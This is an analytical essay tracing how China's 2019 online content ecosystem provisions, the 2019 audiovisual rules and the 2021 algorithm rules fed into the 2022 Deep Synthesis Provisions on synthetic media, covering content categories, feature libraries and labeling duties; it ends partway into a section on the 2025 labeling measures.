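# How China's 2019 content ecosystem provisions shaped the 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions

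## The two sets of rules and the three years between them

China has had binding national rules on synthetic media since 10 January 2023, when the Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) took effect. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using generative algorithms to make or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, including face-swapped videos, cloned voices and chatbot answers. Three years earlier, the same regulator had issued the Provisions on Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (the 2019 Provisions), a much broader text about what may appear on the Chinese internet and who answers for it. Some of its vocabulary recurs in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and the regulator has named the 2019 Provisions as part of their background. It is harder to say how much of the later text comes from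 the earlier one, because much happened in between.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), dates from 2014. Its main job has always been online content, though it has since added cybersecurity and data policy. Matt Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), describes it as "one organization with two nameplates" because it sits inside the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government. Its authority over online content comes from the State Council, China's cabinet, whose notice of authorization the CAC cited in its 2017 rules on online news, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017).

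In China, laws passed by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee rank above administrative regulations, which the State Council makes. Departmental rules, which a ministry or agency makes within its own field, rank below both. *Regulations on Ecological Governance of Network Information (2019)* (2019), an entry in China Justice Observer, lists the 2019 Provisions as a departmental rule, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions have the same rank. Departmental rules are binding but rely heavily on higher-ranking law. For both texts, the CAC claimed authority under the State Council's Internet Information Services Management Measures (the 2000 Measures), and for many violations it referred to the penalties in higher-ranking law. Because the two texts have equal rank, the 2019 Provisions could not serve as a source of legal authority for the Deep Synthesis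 Provisions.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) alone issued the 2019 Provisions (*网络信息内容生态治理规定*), which are dated 15 December 2019 and took effect on 1 March 2020. Their stated purpose is to create a good online ecosystem while protecting citizens' rights, national security and the public interest. Article 2 gives governments, companies, society and internet users the joint task of promoting "positive energy" (a Party term for uplifting content) and dealing with illegal and negative information. The rules ban anyone from producing or spreading illegal information. They treat negative information less strictly, requiring people and platforms to "prevent and resist" it. Article 41 defines producers as those who make, copy or publish content, platforms as those that offer services for spreading it, and users as those who use these services. Most of the 42 articles do not concern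 AI, but Article 12 covers personalized recommendation and Article 23 covers the misuse of new technologies such as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks).

The heads of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions (CAC, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) on 25 November 2022. The purpose clause repeats the aims of protecting national security and citizens' rights and adds "core socialist values", but the Provisions cover only one family of technologies. They also name different parties. A provider offers a deep synthesis service, a technical supporter supplies the technology behind it, and a user makes or spreads content with it. "User" therefore has a different meaning in each text. Someone who makes a face-swap video and posts it is a producer under the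 2019 Provisions but a user under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which have no separate category of producer.

### From a face swap to a draft rule

Official worry about synthetic media is older than the 2019 Provisions. In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television serial in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi, and it immediately went viral. As Sheehan recounts, he took it down within two days and apologized, but the episode had brought deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or sounds, from "deep learning" and "fake") into mainstream Chinese discussion.

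Legislators reacted within two months. In April 2019, the Standing Committee took up a draft of China's first Civil Code that included a new ban on forging a person's likeness by technical means. *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* (Cao, 2019) reports the legislator Shen Chunyao's explanation that some authorities had warned that misuse of the technology harmed national security and the public interest as well as portrait rights. The full Congress adopted the Code on 28 May 2020, according to *2020 NPC Session* (NPC Observer, 2020); Sheehan mistakenly dates the amendment to June. The ban is now Article 1019, and Article 1023 extends the protection to voices (*Civil Code of China*, China Justice Observer, 2020). The Code took effect on 1 January 2021. Because the ban is private law, a person whose face has been forged can bring a claim, but the CAC cannot enforce it. The ban also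 does not cover fakes that show no identifiable person.

Zao, an app released in August 2019, let people put their own faces on film stars. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Its terms gave the company free and permanent use of users' pictures. On 4 September the industry ministry summoned Momo, the firm behind the app, and told it to protect user data and evaluate the security of new technologies more strictly, according to China Daily's *Experts* (2019). Six days later the CAC opened a draft of the 2019 Provisions for public comment, as Xinhua's *Internet watchdog solicits public opinion on draft internet management regulation* (2019) reported. The scandal probably did not prompt the draft, because six days is very little time to write rules for all online content. It does not seem to have reshaped the rules that autumn either, since China Media Project's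 *Mass Line Content Control* (2020) found little substantive change between the draft and the final text.

Zao more clearly influenced another document. On 18 November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video services, the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), or Audiovisual Provisions, which require labels on certain synthetic recordings. In the accompanying interview, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a CAC official named deepfakes as a technology that concentrates and magnifies existing risks. Sheehan reads these rules as probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao. The CAC thus produced two texts within a month that mention deep learning, but only the Audiovisual Provisions had deepfakes among their declared reasons.

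The vocabulary changed in 2020. That May, the Tencent Research Institute, the in-house think tank of the company that makes WeChat, published a report on AI-generated content. Its researchers argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for the whole field and stigmatized useful technology, and they proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. Sheehan found that Chinese state media had never printed the term before.

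The Party was still using the term "deep fakes" in December 2020, when its Central Committee issued a five-year program of legal work, excerpted in DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020). Item 22 lists many internet rules to write or improve, and includes "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes" as examples of new technologies that need them. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) identifies this as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on either technology.

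The CAC regulated recommendation algorithms first. On 31 December 2021, it and three other bodies signed the *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2021), the Algorithm Provisions. In a question-and-answer text carried by Qilu Evening News (2022), the CAC gave the Party's outline as one of its grounds for the rules. The rules also cover "generative and synthetic" algorithms, so they overlapped with the synthetic media rules that the CAC published in draft four weeks later, on 28 January 2022. The draft used Tencent's term for the subject. How the term got there is unknown, though Sheehan considers both direct lobbying and ordinary diffusion through policy circles possible. He adds that the report may have partly backfired on Tencent, because the regulators adopted a broad definition along with the term, which brought text generation and image enhancement under the rules as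 well.

### The CAC's own statement of lineage

The CAC published an explanatory note with the January 2022 draft, covering why the rules were needed, how the drafters had worked and what the articles contained. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces the note in Chinese beneath an English translation of the draft. The note contains the most direct official statement about how the draft derives from earlier rules.

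The CAC gave three reasons for new rules. One was the Party's instructions, including the December 2020 outline. Another was the need to maintain a good online ecosystem, since some people were using the technology to spread illegal information, defame others and impersonate them for fraud. The third was the need to build on existing rules and policy documents. As examples, the CAC named the 2019 Provisions, the Algorithm Provisions and the Audiovisual Provisions, in that order. The CAC wrote that these had set requirements for generative and synthetic algorithms and for making audiovisual and other content with technologies such as deep learning and virtual reality. It said it now needed a dedicated set of rules to clarify and refine the uses of deep synthesis and the duties of providers and users.

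In its note on the draft, the CAC acknowledged the 2019 Provisions and listed them first, ahead of the Algorithm Provisions and the Audiovisual Provisions. But it did not say what each of the three had contributed, and its summary of their content fits the other two better. The summary mentions "generative and synthetic algorithms", a term from the Algorithm Provisions, and audiovisual content made with deep learning, which the Audiovisual Provisions cover. It does not mention content categories or the general responsibility of platforms, the main subjects of the 2019 Provisions. Elsewhere in the note, the CAC described visits to companies and universities, expert seminars and a study of regulation at home and abroad. It presented the draft as a way to carry out and refine three laws and the 2000 Measures, without mentioning the 2019 Provisions there.

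The final text of November 2022 does not name the 2019 Provisions anywhere, even in Article 1, where the issuers list their legal bases. This omission is weaker evidence against descent than it first seems, given the habits of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in related texts, including its March 2025 labeling rules, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (Labeling Measures).

| Text | Form | Legal bases listed in Article 1 |
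|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual Provisions (2019) | Notice | Cybersecurity Law, 2000 Measures, three departmental rules |
| 2019 Provisions | Order No. 5 | National Security Law, Cybersecurity Law, 2000 Measures |
| Algorithm Provisions (2021) | Order No. 9 | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, 2000 Measures |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions (2022) | Order No. 12 | The same four as the Algorithm Provisions |
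| Labeling Measures (2025) | Notice | Cybersecurity Law, Algorithm Provisions, Deep Synthesis Provisions, 2023 interim measures on generative AI |

The CAC cited only higher-ranking instruments in its numbered orders, but it cited departmental rules in the two documents it issued by notice, a form that ranks below those rules. The 2019 Provisions are departmental rules, so their absence from Article 1 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions is expected, whether or not the drafters consulted them. Their absence from the Labeling Measures is a little more telling, because the CAC could cite departmental rules there and cited three others.

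### Sheehan's account

Sheehan traced the terms and requirements of the finished regulations back to their origins. He calls the two CAC texts of late 2019 a "relatively crude preview" of many requirements in the stricter rules of 2021 and 2022. This fits his general view of Chinese technology regulation, in which officials issue a rule quickly, see where it falls short, and write a better one.

He gives the two texts different roles. Of the two, only the Audiovisual Provisions targeted deepfakes. In the 2019 Provisions he picks out the articles on recommendation and on lists of trending topics, which lead most naturally to the Algorithm Provisions. On his account, the 2019 Provisions are more a related text than a direct predecessor of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

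Much of the rest of Sheehan's account concerns influences outside the CAC. Public anger, first over the face-swap clip and then over Zao, drove the timing. Tencent supplied the name "deep synthesis". Foreign debate entered the discussion early. Almost every early state-media article on deepfakes cited American research, starting with an August 2018 piece about a US defense agency's project to detect fake videos, and Tencent's report surveyed American and European bills. The CAC also relied on outside specialists, and Sheehan writes that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred of them.

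His evidence is stronger for the Algorithm Provisions than for the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Advisers told him which magazine article had prompted the Algorithm Provisions' clause on delivery workers. He reports no comparable testimony about which earlier text the drafters of the Deep Synthesis Provisions worked from, so that part of his account relies on chronology and resemblance. The earlier rules may have previewed the later ones without being their source, since the same agency, with the same worries, could have written similar things twice.

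### Three tests of influence

Claims of descent between legal texts can rest on quite different evidence, and it helps to keep the kinds apart.

*Official acknowledgment* means that the CAC itself said the earlier rules were a basis for the later ones. The CAC said this about the 2019 Provisions as a whole in the drafting note, but never about any particular article.

*Shared wording* means that the same phrase appears in both texts. Checking for it requires the Chinese, because translation hides repetitions. *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, the English version by Hao (2019), translates the single term for negative information (不良信息) as "harmful", "adverse" and "unhealthy" in different articles. Matches also need to be checked against other possible sources. Article 2 of the 2019 Provisions and the CAC's drafting note both mention a comprehensive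 governance system for the internet and a clean cyberspace, but the CAC was quoting the report of the Party's 2017 congress, so this overlap does not show borrowing from the 2019 Provisions. A match is much stronger evidence if the phrase is missing from the Audiovisual Provisions, the Algorithm Provisions, the 2000 Measures and the Party's own documents. The January 2022 draft also helps, since it shows whether a phrase was there from the start or was added during revision.

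*Dependence* is the test of whether the later text needs the earlier one to have a definite meaning. Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions clearly depends on another text, though that text is the Algorithm Provisions rather than the 2019 Provisions. It requires providers whose services can sway public opinion to file their algorithms with the state "according to" the Algorithm Provisions. The draft set a deadline of ten working days, but the final article sets none, so companies have to look it up in the Algorithm Provisions. Dependence is the hardest of the tests to pass by accident, but it shows how the rules work together, not what the drafters intended. No article refers to the 2019 Provisions this openly. The most likely unstated dependence is in Article 10, which requires providers to detect and deal with "illegal and negative information", a phrase that the Deep Synthesis Provisions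 never define.

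## Illegal and negative information in the two texts

The meaning of "illegal and negative information" determines whether Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions depends on the 2019 Provisions. In 2019 the CAC listed what counts as illegal and what counts as negative, as part of a scheme that sorts online content into three classes.

### The three classes of 2019

Article 5 of the 2019 Provisions lists seven kinds of content the state encourages. In Hao's translation, the list starts with material propagating Xi Jinping Thought and also includes Party policy, economic achievements, core socialist values and content that raises China's cultural influence abroad.

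Article 6 of the 2019 provisions lists eleven kinds of illegal information, including subversion, leaks of state secrets, promotion of terrorism, incitement of ethnic hatred, pornography, rumors that disturb economic and social order, and insult or slander. The eleventh item covers anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit.

Article 7 lists nine kinds of negative information. They include headlines that badly misrepresent the story, hyped gossip and scandal, improper comments on disasters, sexual innuendo, gore, regional discrimination, vulgarity, and content that might lead children to copy unsafe acts. The ninth is any other content with an adverse effect on the online ecosystem. This catch-all is much looser than the one in Article 6 because it doesn't refer to any other law, so the CAC can decide what harms the ecosystem.

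| Class | Producers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged (Article 5) | No duty, only encouragement to make it | No duty, only encouragement to display it on home pages, trending lists and similar spots |
| Illegal (Article 6) | Must not make, copy or publish it | Must not spread it |
| Negative (Article 7) | Must take measures to prevent and resist it | Must prevent and resist its spread, and keep it out of those prominent spots |

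The difference between illegal and negative information matters more to producers than to platforms. Under Article 34, someone who posts illegal information faces warnings, restrictions or account closure. No such clause covers producers of negative information, only a general one on serious violations. A platform that finds either kind must immediately deal with it "in accordance with the law", keep records and report it. The rules don't specify what dealing with negative information involves, and it could mean less than deletion. The penalties are most specific on placement. If a platform shows negative information in a prominent spot, the local CAC office can summon it, warn it and eventually order it to stop updating.

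Most of the 2019 Provisions' list of illegal content is much older. Article 15 of the 2000 Measures already banned nine kinds of content, from opposing the basic principles of the Constitution to insult and slander, and the CAC kept all nine with small changes of wording. It added terrorism and extremism as one item and the defamation of heroes and martyrs as another. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 had already banned promoting terrorism online, and a 2018 statute already protected heroes and martyrs. But the 2000 Measures had no category for encouraged or negative content. A later rule about negative content is therefore more likely to come from the 2019 Provisions than a later rule against illegal content, which could have come from earlier law.

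### What the Deep Synthesis Provisions do with them

The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no counterpart to the 2019 list of encouraged content. Article 4 tells providers to keep to the correct political direction, but it names no content that they should promote. The CAC had instead put the duty to promote content in the Algorithm Provisions, where Article 11 requires services to present "mainstream" content on home pages and trending lists. This makes sense because the encouraged class is mostly about display, and a face-swapping tool has no home page on which to display content.

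Article 6 of the 2022 Provisions addresses illegal information by forbidding anyone to use deep synthesis for information "prohibited by laws or administrative regulations", as translated in *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and standards. This wording omits departmental rules such as the 2019 Provisions. A provider can therefore use the 2000 Measures and the Cybersecurity Law to find out what Article 6 bans, without consulting the 2019 Provisions. The ban does not cover negative information, which at the time only a departmental rule defined in general terms.

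The January 2022 draft, by contrast, had its own short list in Article 6, in the version that DigiChina published: inciting subversion, endangering national security and social stability, obscenity, false information, and violations of other people's reputation, image, privacy and intellectual property rights. This list is closer to Article 9 of the Audiovisual Provisions than to the 2019 list. Article 9 names the same four personal rights in the same order and begins with nearly the same sentence, while the 2019 list does not mention intellectual property and mentions a person's image only in connection with heroes and martyrs. The drafters therefore seem to have taken the list from a source other than the 2019 provisions.

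In the final text, the CAC and the two ministries replaced the list with a general reference to higher law. They also added a ban on using deep synthesis to make or spread fake news. This ban had precedents in the Audiovisual Provisions and the Algorithm Provisions. The 2019 Provisions ban rumors that disturb economic and social order but have no separate item for fake news.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions mention negative information only in Article 10. Providers must review user inputs and the system's outputs, and must build a "feature library" (特征库) for identifying illegal and negative information. In practice, such a library is a collection of words, images or other patterns that software can check content against. For a sense of scale, a 2024 technical document on chatbots and other generative services calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week.

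The feature library clause in Article 10 comes from the Algorithm Provisions; the 2019 Provisions do not mention feature libraries. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's Chinese text, the words about building the library and improving its "standards, rules and procedures" for new entries match Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions character for character. The draft differed in referring to "deep synthesis information content", but the revision removed that difference. On wording alone, the 2019 Provisions influenced Article 10 at most indirectly, through the Algorithm Provisions.

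### Does Article 10 need the 2019 lists?

The argument that it does can be set out like this:

1. Article 10 makes providers identify and deal with negative information, and no article of the Deep Synthesis Provisions defines it.
2. The CAC had defined it in Article 7 of the 2019 Provisions, a binding rule on online content in general.
3. When a regulator reuses its own defined term in a later rule on a related subject, the term keeps its meaning unless the regulator indicates otherwise.
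4. Therefore providers must read the list in Article 7 into Article 10.

The same argument is much weaker for illegal information, because higher-ranking law supplies that list anyway.

The phrase "illegal and negative information" predates 2019. It has been in the name of China's national hotline for reporting such content online since 2004, and it was already official vocabulary when the Cyberspace Administration of China used it in Article 2 of the 2019 Provisions. The phrase alone therefore does not prove that the 2022 Provisions borrowed from the 2019 ones. But a company could not learn from the hotline's name what to put in a database. Someone relying on the ordinary meaning of "negative information" might guess that it covers gore, though they would be less likely to guess that it covers misleading headlines or improper comments on a flood.

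The missing cross-reference is a more serious problem, because the CAC had included one in Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions. As translated in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), the second half of that article requires services to stop transmitting illegal information but to handle negative information according to the rules on governing the online content ecosystem. In Chinese, that last phrase is the title of the 2019 Provisions with "relevant" added before the final word. Eleven months later, the CAC reused the feature-library clause in the Deep Synthesis Provisions but left out the cross-reference. One could infer that it no longer wanted providers to look to the 2019 Provisions.

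That inference seems weak because the two sets of rules overlap. A company that offers a deep synthesis service will usually have to follow the Algorithm Provisions too, and Article 9 of those provisions refers it to the 2019 Provisions whether or not Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions does. The omission may still have changed something, since Article 10 has a single instruction for both illegal and negative information, while the Algorithm Provisions have a separate one for each.

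The argument gets some outside support from the document on generative AI with the keyword library, which China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards issued in February 2024. The document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), defines "illegal and unhealthy information" (a shorter form of the same Chinese phrase) as the eleven illegal and nine negative types in the 2019 Provisions. Developers had to reject any source of training data in which such information made up more than 5 percent. Because the document supports the 2023 measures on generative AI rather than the Deep Synthesis Provisions, it is evidence of how the regulator's own experts understood the phrase but does not settle what Article 10 means.

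The national standard that grew out of the 2024 document took effect on 1 November 2025. Its terms section no longer contains the definition, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard keeps the 5 percent limit, but a note explains the phrase mainly through 29 safety risks in the standard's own appendix. The 2024 document had the same note alongside the definition. "Must" is therefore a little too strong in the argument's conclusion, because the 2019 list is the default meaning of negative information in Article 10, and another official text can displace it.

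### Three AI-generated examples

A sexually suggestive but lawful image of an invented adult is not pornography, so it falls outside Article 6 of both texts. It does fit the item on sexual innuendo in Article 7 of the 2019 Provisions, and if Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions incorporates that list, an image generator must detect the image and act on it. Article 10 goes further than the 2019 platform duties, which applied to services that spread content, because it also covers tools whose users never post the result. If the image shows a real person who did not agree to it, it is probably illegal because it violates that person's rights.

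A sensational disaster clip could be either illegal or negative information. A fake video of a dam bursting, posted as real, is a rumor and becomes illegal information if it disturbs public order. If it imitates a news report, it may also fall under the 2022 ban on fake news. A clip that dramatizes a real flood with screaming victims and a lurid title can be negative information even if it is clearly labeled as AI and deceives nobody, because the items on gore, exaggerated titles and improper comments on disasters do not all depend on falsehood.

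The satirical video of an official is the hardest to classify because neither text mentions satire. A censor could treat it as illegal, either as an insult or as harm to the honor of the state. A more lenient censor could treat it as negative, either for vulgarity or under the catch-all for the online ecosystem. It could also be neither, since Article 41 of China's Constitution gives citizens the right to criticize officials. The final Deep Synthesis Provisions increase the risk for satirists by adding harm to the "image of the nation" to the draft's examples of forbidden activities. Strictly, this is only an example of what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, so another law must still ban it, but few providers are likely to rely on that point. Quartz expected the rules to end deepfakes that combine Xi Jinping with Winnie the Pooh.

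### The complaint about vagueness

In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, a comment in Nature Machine Intelligence, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the January draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions would give platforms more responsibility for preserving social stability and could restrict online freedoms. They read the draft as a sign that the Party was prepared to protect itself against the threats of new technology.

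*China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence, objects that the general principles are "left to wide interpretation". It quotes a sentence from the draft of Article 6 as the law. It also says the principles "criminalize" conduct, which is too strong, because under the final text conduct is criminal only if it amounts to a crime under other law. The objection still applies to the final version, though, because "harm the societal public interest" is no more precise than the draft's "destroying social stability".

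The vagueness of Article 10 probably matters more for ordinary speech. A provider that misses negative information risks punishment, while one that blocks a harmless joke risks a user complaint through the appeals channel that Article 12 requires. A cautious company will therefore fill its feature library with doubtful cases, and lawful content will disappear without any official having banned it. This argument rests on incentives, and measuring the effect would require data on what providers block. The standards committee did see a danger of overblocking in generative AI. Its 2024 document requires at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, including questions about China's political system and history.

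In its drafting note, the CAC listed abuses such as defamation and fraud and argued that there was an urgent need to draw "bottom lines" and "red lines". This is a convincing reason for rules against impersonating someone to steal money. But every abuse named in that passage is illegal, and the CAC does not explain in the note why providers should also look for content that is merely vulgar or sensational. The complaint about vagueness is strongest for such content, because a red line is of little use if nobody can tell where it is.

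### The 2026 plan to move the classes into higher law

The three classes may soon have a stronger legal basis. On 3 July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a second public consultation on a complete revision of the 2000 Measures, with comments due by 2 August. The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and combine duties now spread across dozens of rules, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

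Articles 23 to 25 would write the categories of encouraged, illegal and negative information into an administrative regulation, which ranks one level above the 2019 Provisions. The encouraged category shrinks to one sentence about socialist values, culture and national unity, and drops the reference to Xi Jinping Thought. The illegal category has nine items, some broader than before. It replaces "rumors" with "false or misleading information" and adds bans on inciting illegal assemblies and on insulting soldiers and veterans.

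Article 25 describes negative information much more briefly than the 2019 provisions did. Instead of nine items, it mentions content that hypes major policies, emergencies or major legal cases, or that may affect the physical and mental health of minors. The Chinese word for "and the like" follows, so the description is open-ended, and the 2019 list could still serve as a guide to what else it covers. The lurid flood video would easily fit the new wording, and the suggestive image would fit if minors were likely to see it.

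The draft would shorten the description of negative information but make the duties stricter. Providers would still have to "prevent and resist" such information, but under Article 27 they would have to stop transmitting it as soon as they found it and take measures such as deletion or blocking, exactly as for illegal information. According to a summary of the draft carried by the financial news outlet Yicai, the Cyberspace Administration of China would also forbid operators of influential accounts to produce negative information. For these operators, there would be little difference between negative and illegal information. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions could then also cover their AI-generated videos containing negative information, since an administrative regulation would prohibit the content.

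No public report of the revision's adoption had appeared by early December 2026. On 5 November, the State Council published a decision that amended parts of 14 administrative regulations and repealed four others. Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise, repeal certain administrative regulations* (2026) highlights only a regulation on river management and one on liability for sea passengers. A decision that changes "certain provisions" is also unlikely to contain a rewrite that would more than triple the number of articles.

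## The clause on misuse of deep learning and the origin of labeling

The 2019 Provisions mention the technology behind deepfakes only in Article 23. In Hao's translation, the article bars users, producers and platforms from using "new technologies or applications such as deep learning or virtual reality" for activities that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. If any sentence of the 2019 Provisions led to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, this one is the obvious candidate.

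Article 23 adds almost nothing to what was already illegal. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud with or without it. Like Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, it does not cover negative information. Article 38 refers to other laws and regulations for penalties. Article 23 may still have been useful as a warning, or as something for a local CAC office to cite, but it does not require anyone to label a fake, assess a tool before release or get the consent of the person shown.

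Article 23 also largely does not cover the companies that make the tools. A firm that only sells face-swapping software is arguably neither a platform nor a producer as the 2019 Provisions define them, so the article covers its customers but probably not the firm.

One change in the drafting of the Deep Synthesis Provisions probably came from the Algorithm Provisions rather than from Article 23. Article 6 of the January 2022 draft, translated by Creemers (2022), banned activities prohibited by "laws and regulations" (法律法规). The final text has "laws, administrative regulations" (法律、行政法规). Article 23 uses the same phrase, but so does Article 6 of the Algorithm Provisions, in the Chinese text that Toner and colleagues reproduce, and that article is closer to the final text in other ways. It bans prohibited activities and prohibited information in separate clauses, and its examples include harm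 to the public interest and disruption of the economic order. The final Deep Synthesis Provisions include both examples, which the January draft lacked.

### The stricter text of November 2019

Four weeks before the 2019 Provisions, the Cyberspace Administration of China had gone much further in the Audiovisual Provisions. Oddly, the stricter text ranks lower, because it is only a notice.

Its rules on "deep learning, virtual reality" and similar technologies are in Articles 10 to 13:

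- Article 10 requires a security assessment when a provider uses the technology to launch an audio or video service with "media attributes" or the power to mobilize society.
- Article 11 requires providers and users to label "non-genuine" (非真实) audio and video conspicuously. It also bans both from using the technology to make or spread fake news.
- Article 12 requires providers to deploy tools for detecting non-genuine recordings. If they find one without a label, they must stop transmitting it until they have labeled it.
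- Article 13 requires a mechanism for refuting rumors that users spread with fake images, audio or video.

Only the last of these duties has a counterpart in the 2019 Provisions, and the match is loose. Article 9 requires platforms to improve their systems for handling online rumors, regardless of the technology used, but does not mention refuting them.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions have versions of most of these rules, and some are very close. The fake-news ban in Article 6 binds both providers and users, as in the Audiovisual Provisions, and both texts follow it with a sentence on reposting news from approved outlets. The ban in the Algorithm Provisions binds only providers. On the rumor clause, *虚拟数字人系列之六* (Duan, Xu and Wang, 2022), a client note from the law firm Han Kun, says that the draft inherited the requirement in Article 13 of the Audiovisual Provisions. This fits the Chinese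 wording, which is nearly the same except that the draft has "false information" where the older text has "rumors".

The security assessment requirement predates the 2019 Audiovisual Provisions. The Han Kun lawyers found the duty in Article 20 of the draft the same in substance as the one in those provisions, and they also cited 2018 CAC rules on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". Article 20 uses that phrase rather than the 2019 term "media attributes", so the Audiovisual Provisions are probably not its main source.

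### The parts of the 2022 definition

The definition of deep synthesis technology is in Article 23 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which happens to have the same number as the 2019 clause. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the two ministries defined the technology as the use of "deep learning, virtual reality and other generative and synthetic algorithms" to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information.

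Both late-2019 texts give "deep learning, virtual reality" (深度学习、虚拟现实) as an example of "new technologies and applications". The 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions keep the pair but use it as an example of "generative and synthetic" algorithms (生成合成类), one of the five classes in Article 2 of the Algorithm Provisions. Virtual reality fits this class badly because it is a way of presenting a scene to a viewer, not a kind of algorithm. Someone writing the definition from scratch would probably not have chosen it, so the drafters almost certainly carried the pair over from earlier CAC texts.

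It is harder to tell which text the drafters used. The shared phrase doesn't favor either source, because it would have turned up whichever one they used. The dates don't settle the matter either. The Audiovisual Provisions came out first in final form, but the CAC had published a draft of the 2019 Provisions two months before that. Both texts may also have taken the phrase from some internal formula.

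Labels, the ban on fake news made with deep learning and the halt on unlabeled recordings all point to the Audiovisual Provisions as a source, because Article 23 of the 2019 Provisions has none of them. Nothing unique to Article 23 points to it in the same way. Its pair of examples is also in the Audiovisual Provisions, and its ban on illegal uses is also in the Algorithm Provisions. The drafters may well have read Article 23, but the wording does not show that they did.

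The range of media in the Deep Synthesis Provisions seems closer to that of the 2019 Provisions, which cover all online content, than to that of the Audiovisual Provisions, which cover only sound and video. But the Algorithm Provisions are not limited to particular media either, and Sheehan traces the broad definition to Tencent's report. The drafters also widened the list of technologies during revision. The January draft mentioned generating faces, but only enhancing and repairing other images. The final text adds general image generation and digital humans.

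### Who has to label what

Articles 16 to 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions set out the labeling rules. Under Article 16, a provider must use technical means to mark everything its service generates or edits, without interfering with use, and must keep logs. The draft included an explanation that the marks should let a provider recognize and trace its own output, but the final text omits it.

Article 17 adds a conspicuous label where a service may confuse or mislead the public. It covers five types of service:

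1. chatbots, writing tools and other services that imitate a person in text;
2. synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity;
3. generated, swapped or manipulated faces, and manipulated body movements;
4. immersive, realistic virtual scenes;
5. any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

Providers of other deep synthesis services only have to offer a labeling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks.

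The final text added the condition about confusion. The draft required conspicuous labels for all five types of service, whether or not anyone might be confused. The ban on removing labels was also new, and does not appear in the two 2019 texts or the Algorithm Provisions.

| Text | What needs a conspicuous label | Who must add it | What happens to unlabeled content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Provisions | Nothing | Nobody | No rule |
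| Audiovisual Provisions | Non-genuine audio and video made with deep learning or similar technology | Providers and users | Provider stops transmission until it has added a label |
| Algorithm Provisions | Generated or synthetic information of any kind | Provider that finds it unlabeled | Provider must label it before transmission continues |
| Deep Synthesis draft | Output of the five service types | Providers | Provider stops transmission until it has added a label |
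| Deep Synthesis Provisions | Output of the five types that may confuse the public | Providers | No rule |

The duty to label synthetic content began with the Audiovisual Provisions, which required labels on synthetic audio and video. Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions is strange on its own, because it covers what providers must do with unlabeled synthetic content although no article of those Provisions requires a label. The CAC's general rules did not require labels on synthetic text and images until the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect in 2023.

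The drafters used both texts in Article 15 of the draft. Its instruction to "immediately stop transmitting the information" (立即停止传输该信息) matches Article 12 of the Audiovisual Provisions character for character. The rest, which allows transmission to continue once there is a conspicuous label (作出显著标识后，方可继续传输), matches Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions just as exactly. These matches are about the strongest textual evidence of borrowing possible, and they do not involve the 2019 Provisions.

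The CAC and the two ministries then dropped Article 15 from the final text. They may have thought it redundant, since the Algorithm Provisions already required a label before further transmission. The article also suited a video platform better than a company that makes an editing tool and transmits nothing. Dropping it probably changed little for platforms already covered by the Algorithm Provisions.

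### Visible and hidden labels since 2025

The Deep Synthesis Provisions did not specify what a label should look like. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Labeling Measures, specify this together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

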